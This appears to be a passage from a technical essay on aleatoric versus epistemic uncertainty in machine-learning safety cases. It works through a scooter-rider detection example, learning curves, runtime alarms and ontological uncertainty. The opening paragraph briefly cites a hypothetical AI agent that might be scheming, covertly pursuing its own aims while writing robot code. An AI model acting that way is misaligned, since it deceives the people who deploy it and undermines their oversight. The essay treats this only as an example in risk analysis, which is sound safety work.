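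In their account, aleatory uncertainty dominates in the upper rows and epistemic uncertainty in the lower ones. Their third-row example is a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots, when the agent might be scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). Here "epistemic" describes what people know about a whole system, and nobody computes it from ensemble disagreement, so the faults of the entropy formula don't undermine this use of the word. Those faults matter when a safety case relies on a model's own uncertainty score, as it might for a pedestrian detector, which belongs in the second row.

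### Five detectors that agree

Suppose a car uses five networks, all trained on the same street scenes, to classify road users as pedestrians or cyclists. Its specification counts people on electric scooters as cyclists, because both move faster than people on foot, but the training data contain no scooters. When a scooter rider appears, standing upright, the networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.97, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97.

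The average is 0.97, which has an entropy of 0.194 bit. The networks' own entropies are 0.194 bit for each of the three that say 0.97, 0.141 for the one that says 0.98 and 0.242 for the one that says 0.96. The entropy formula therefore gives:

| Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.194 bit | 0.193 bit | 0.001 bit |

The split counts more than 99% of the uncertainty as aleatoric, so a gap in the training data looks like noise. Total uncertainty is also low, less than half that of a 90/10 prediction, so an alarm based on it would probably not go off either.

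The error could be dangerous, because a car that predicts walking speed could drive into the path of a scooter. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres, and a scooter at 25 km/h covers about 14.

### Whether the training data suffice

Vonderhaar and colleagues infer a gap in the data from high epistemic uncertainty. Low uncertainty doesn't show that there is no gap, and they acknowledge that a network can be confident and wrong about classes missing from its training. In Young's experiment, disagreement almost vanished while the networks still lacked the answer. The five detectors may likewise agree because the same data led them to the same unsupported prediction.

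Even a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not show that the training data suffice. If a camera is so blurred that the best possible detector misses 30% of pedestrians, a network could match that detector and have no epistemic uncertainty left. More data from that camera wouldn't help, but the network would still be unsafe. Whether the data suffice depends on how well the detector must perform, and the estimate doesn't include that requirement.

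*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives conditions under which more data is guaranteed to reduce epistemic uncertainty. The data must grow without limit and cover the input space well enough, and the learning algorithm must have enough capacity to approximate the true distribution. But coverage of the input space is most of what an assessor wants to establish, so a safety argument that assumes it is nearly circular. If engineers have checked the epistemic uncertainty estimate, for example by retraining on fresh samples, a low value can support the narrower conclusion that more examples from the same source would barely change predictions on inputs from that source.

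Learning curves provide more direct evidence. Engineers train the detector on increasing amounts of data and measure its errors on held-out examples, separately for each kind of road user. Suppose they obtain these results:

| Share of training data | Errors on pedestrians | Errors on scooter riders |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 1.6% | 21% |
| Half | 0.8% | 20% |
| All | 0.4% | 20% |

If the requirement is 0.5%, there is enough data for pedestrians but not for scooter riders, and the flat curve for scooter riders suggests that more of the same scenes won't help. The curves should show errors rather than uncertainty because, as Alamri and colleagues point out, more data may make an overconfident model more uncertain while bringing it closer to reality.

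A flat curve is a reason to look for a new source of data. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing how physicists and machine-learning researchers view uncertainty, risk assessors emphasize collecting different types of data over repeating the same experimental design. In Rueß and Burton's example, driving for five hours on an Alaskan highway reveals less about real-world driving than collecting scenes at the Gate of India.

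Engineers can also check coverage without using the model's scores. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) sets out a safety argument for machine-learning functions and applies it to a network that recognizes pedestrians. Its evidence about the data includes a selection policy, a link from each required property of the dataset to a safety requirement, and a comparison of the data with the defined range of inputs and with conditions known to cause hazards. Vonderhaar and colleagues compare the training images with two ontologies, or structured descriptions, one covering the domain and the other image quality. These checks would reveal the missing scooters if someone had listed scooters as something the data should cover.

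### From "aleatoric" to "acceptable"

Aleatoric uncertainty is not necessarily irreducible. Tambon and colleagues name noisy sensors and a lack of meaningful features as causes of it, and an engineer can replace a sensor or, as *JUCAL* suggests, measure more features. In the scooter example, a radar that measures the rider's speed would rule out walking almost at once. Elsewhere in their review, Tambon and colleagues make the narrower claim that larger datasets can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is correct for the true aleatoric uncertainty.

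The estimate may also not reflect randomness. The formula counts any uncertainty that all the networks share as noise, so it can return 0.193 bit even if nothing about the scooter rider is random or ambiguous.

Irreducible uncertainty can still be unacceptable. Suppose 3% of the road users who look like this one are moving fast, and no available sensor can pick them out. If a fleet of cars meets 1,000 such road users a day, it will misjudge about 30 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the cars do next and how badly people could be hurt. The York guidance gives four responses to an assurance deficit, and irreducibility is mainly a reason against one of them, gathering more information. The engineers can still change the design or restrict where the car drives, and if they accept the risk, they need a separate justification.

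The inference is reasonable under stricter conditions: the inputs and the model are fixed for the decision at hand, independent evidence shows that the outcomes really vary, and someone has compared the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. Barrett and colleagues apply the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough for the purpose. If a manufacturer can't change the camera before release, its engineers may treat the uncertainty due to that camera as irreducible. They should also record when the simplification will stop being true enough, such as when the next model gets a better camera.

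Repeated labels can test whether an image is ambiguous. Suppose five people who know the specification independently label the rider "cyclist". If the probability of a "cyclist" label were 3%, this would happen about once in 41 million cases, so the detectors' estimate must be wrong. Unanimous labels are much weaker evidence when they agree with the detectors. If all five people call a figure a pedestrian, the true probability of that label could be 100% or 97%, since even at 97% all five would agree on it 86% of the time. Distinguishing these cases takes many more labels, or many similar images with two labels each.

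Engineers can test whether the uncertainty is reducible by running the detector on the same encounters with and without another sensor. If adding radar cuts the error rate from 20% to 2%, most of the errors were avoidable, regardless of how the uncertainty was split into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

### Catching unfamiliar inputs at runtime

A car could compute epistemic uncertainty for each image as it drives and slow down when the score is high. Gansch and Adee recommend such components as one way to tolerate uncertainty. But the five detectors would give the scooter rider a score of 0.001 bit and raise no alarm. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that an ensemble's epistemic score was no better than its aleatoric score at detecting examples of a class missing from the training data.

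The inference can hold for particular kinds of unfamiliar input. In *ValUES*, for example, epistemic scores detected the shifted images on all three datasets. But Tambon and colleagues warn that a detector's test results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. They add that detection methods offer no guarantee about the unfamiliar inputs that the detector passes as safe, which matter most for certification.

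Burton and Herd find three weaknesses in an argument that relies on such a detector. Engineers can't define unfamiliar inputs precisely until they have defined the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so evidence that the detector works is hard to collect. It is also hard to show how many of the system's failures come from unfamiliar inputs, and therefore how much the detector would help. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests, including some with synthetic images, and experiments that measure how often unfamiliar inputs lead to errors.

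The claim in a safety case should therefore name the shifts, such as scooter riders, fog or a replacement camera. The engineers should fix the alarm threshold before the test and report both the unfamiliar inputs it misses and the false alarms. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs but also goes off for 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million inputs, it will catch 900 unfamiliar ones, miss 100, and raise 49,950 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. A car that brakes hard at every alarm would create a new hazard. Vonderhaar and colleagues note that handing control to a driver takes time, during which an accident can happen.

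If an alarm is meant to prevent mistakes of every kind, engineers can directly measure how well it does so. Tambon and colleagues describe two measures, the remaining error rate and the remaining accuracy rate. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, and an alarm rejects 60 of these along with 900 correct predictions. The remaining error rate is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, and the remaining accuracy rate is 90%. Neither figure depends on whether the score that triggers the alarm actually measures epistemic uncertainty.

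### Rewriting the claim

A safety case that took the split at face value might say: "Epistemic uncertainty about this road user is 0.001 bit, so the training data suffice. The remaining 0.193 bit is irreducible noise." The evidence supports a much smaller claim, and the rest belongs in a record of the assurance deficit:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Supported claim | Five networks trained on the same street scenes agree about this image, with "pedestrian" probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98. |
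| Claim still without support | In its area of operation, the car treats at least 99% of the scooter riders it meets as fast-moving road users. |
| Assurance deficit | The training and test data contain no scooter riders. The networks may share an error that their agreement can't reveal. |
| Evidence to collect | Tests on 300 independently chosen scooter riders from the area of operation, none of whom may appear in the training data. |
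| Interim measure | The car uses radar to check speed, or does not drive where scooters are common. |

The test needs 300 riders because a car that handled only 99% of riders correctly would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 300 independent encounters without an error. A test with no errors would therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the car handles at least 99% of riders correctly. A target of 99.9% would take about 3,000 riders. Three hundred pictures of the same rider would not count as independent encounters, and the result applies only to riders like those in the test.

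The rewritten claim is about the car's behaviour rather than a network's output. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification for AI in mass-produced vehicles, also addresses undesired behaviour at the vehicle level.

The deficit could have serious consequences. Burton and Herd define an assurance gap as the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate in actual operation. In the learning curves, the detector's error rate is 0.4% for pedestrians and 20% for scooter riders, so a test that includes only pedestrians gives an estimate of 0.4%. If 1% of the road users a car meets are scooter riders, the real rate is 0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.6%. If 10% are, it is about 2.4%. The detector would give any individual image the same scores in both cases.

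### When the categories themselves are in doubt

So far the specification has counted scooter riders as cyclists, so the engineers only lacked examples. But "cyclist" may also be the wrong category. A rider may leave the road for the pavement at 25 km/h, then step off and continue on foot. Neither "pedestrian" nor "cyclist" may predict these movements well enough. Doubt about whether the chosen variables and categories are adequate is called ontological uncertainty. Gansch and Adee give the example of astronomers who model the motion of two planets and then observe behaviour that they can explain only by adding a third, however precisely they measure the first two.

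Authors use the phrases "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" in conflicting ways. Gansch and Adee call epistemic uncertainty the "known-unknown" and ontological uncertainty the "unknown-unknown". Rueß and Burton use "unknown unknown" for epistemic uncertainty and "known unknown" for aleatoric. A safety case that uses these phrases without defining them could mislead readers about which uncertainties the engineers have examined.

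No score computed inside the model can measure ontological uncertainty. Suppose the same car drives in two cities, one of which bans electric scooters. If its camera records the same image of a pedestrian in both, the networks return the same probabilities, so any score calculated from them is also the same. Yet two categories may be enough in one city and not in the other, because that depends on the traffic and on what the car has to decide, and neither is an input to the calculation.

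An engineer could add categories, or average over several models that use different ones. This covers only the alternatives that somebody has listed, and the longer list may also be incomplete. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that this is true of any finite specification, and that what falls outside it "does not appear as wider error bars; it does not appear at all". (Fauriat discloses that a language model generated the paper's prose.) An object outside the categories may still look odd enough to raise an uncertainty score, so a high score is a useful clue, but a low score provides no reassurance that the object fits one of the categories.

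Repeated labels can also mislead when the categories are wrong. Suppose five people must label the scooter rider as "pedestrian" or "cyclist" without guidance. If three choose one and two the other, the labels have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which looks like severe ambiguity, even though all five can see that the picture shows someone on a scooter. Letting annotators answer "neither" would reveal the problem.

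Does a third label improve a safety argument? Gansch and Adee show how it could with a camera that recognizes only cars and pedestrians. They add an "unknown" object to their model of the world and assign these probabilities:

| Actual object | Share of objects | "Car" | "Pedestrian" | Car or pedestrian | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60% | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 30% | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
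| Unknown | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The "car or pedestrian" column represents the analysts' uncertainty about how well the classifier performs, not an output of the camera system. (The last row adds up to only 0.9, apparently by mistake.) With these figures, an object that the system classifies as "none" is an unknown object 63% of the time, which suggests that the car should not treat "none" as an empty road.

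But the figures in the last row are assumed rather than measured, and two of them rule out the failure in the scooter example by giving an unknown object no chance of a definite "car" or "pedestrian" output. If the camera system instead classified half of all unknown objects as pedestrians, about 15% of its "pedestrian" outputs would be wrong for this reason. The label improves the argument by allowing for the possibility, but any number assigned to it needs evidence from outside the model.

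Field observation can supply some of that evidence. Suppose people review recordings of 10,000 road users, sort them into as many kinds as they need, and find five kinds that appear only once. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next road user is of a kind not yet seen is about 5 in 10,000. The estimate is possible because the reviewers, unlike the classifier, can create new categories. It assumes that traffic stays the same and that the reviewers notice the differences that matter.

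The best reason to label ontological uncertainty separately is that reducing it takes different work. For epistemic uncertainty, Gansch and Adee recommend more observation and refining the existing model. For ontological uncertainty, they recommend analyzing the domain more thoroughly, extending the model, and monitoring after release. They concede that the boundary is blurred, and ontological uncertainty is also a lack of knowledge, so it is epistemic in the ordinary sense. The label is worth having if it makes someone responsible for the analysis and monitoring, but if it only adds a third number to a report, readers may assume the engineers have dealt with something they haven't examined.

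Engineers can also make the categories matter less. One of Burton and Herd's remedies for an incomplete definition of "pedestrian" is to simplify the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. A car that tracks the speed of every obstacle and keeps clear of its path can avoid the scooter rider even if it has no category for scooter riders. Another remedy is to restrict where the car operates so that it encounters fewer kinds of object.

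### The case for keeping the split

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are worth keeping in safety cases because the distinction is useful even where the scores are not. Asking which uncertainties could be reduced makes engineers look for missing sensors, missing data and untested assumptions, which they would have no reason to do if they treated every error as noise.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also reveals dependent failures, as with the two redundant channels that share a design flaw. Barrett and colleagues give a related example of how Assurance 2.0 handles both kinds, using a theory that links a system's reliability to the probability that it has no faults. That probability is epistemic, since whether the system has faults is a fixed fact, while the rate at which a faulty version would fail is aleatory.

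Finally, the distinction helps engineers decide how to spend money. In the scooter example, they can compare the costs of filming scooter riders, fitting a radar and collecting more ordinary street scenes, and run small tests of how much each reduces errors. Barrett and colleagues give similar advice for whole AI systems, recommending that when little is known about a system, people make decisions in ways that increase understanding of it, for instance by deploying it gradually.

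These uses depend on people asking what they don't know and what would change that, not on an ensemble dividing 0.194 bit correctly. A sensible compromise is to follow the Object Management Group's standard, which separates the kind of uncertainty from its reducibility, and to state which interventions would reduce the uncertainty, as Alamri and colleagues advise.

Anyone who does report a numerical split should declare at least five things with it. For the five detectors, the declaration might read:

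| Item | Declaration | What could change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | Networks of one design with two categories | A different design, or a category for scooter riders |
| Inputs | Single camera images | Video or radar, which would reveal speed |
| Data source | Street scenes without scooters | Scenes from a city where scooters are common |
| Estimator | Entropy formula, five networks with different random starts | More varied networks, or a measure of distance from the training data |
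| Decision | Whether to expect walking speed | Whether to brake for any obstacle at all |

If one of these entries changes after release, for instance because scooter hire starts in the city, the engineers should review every claim that relies on the reported figures.
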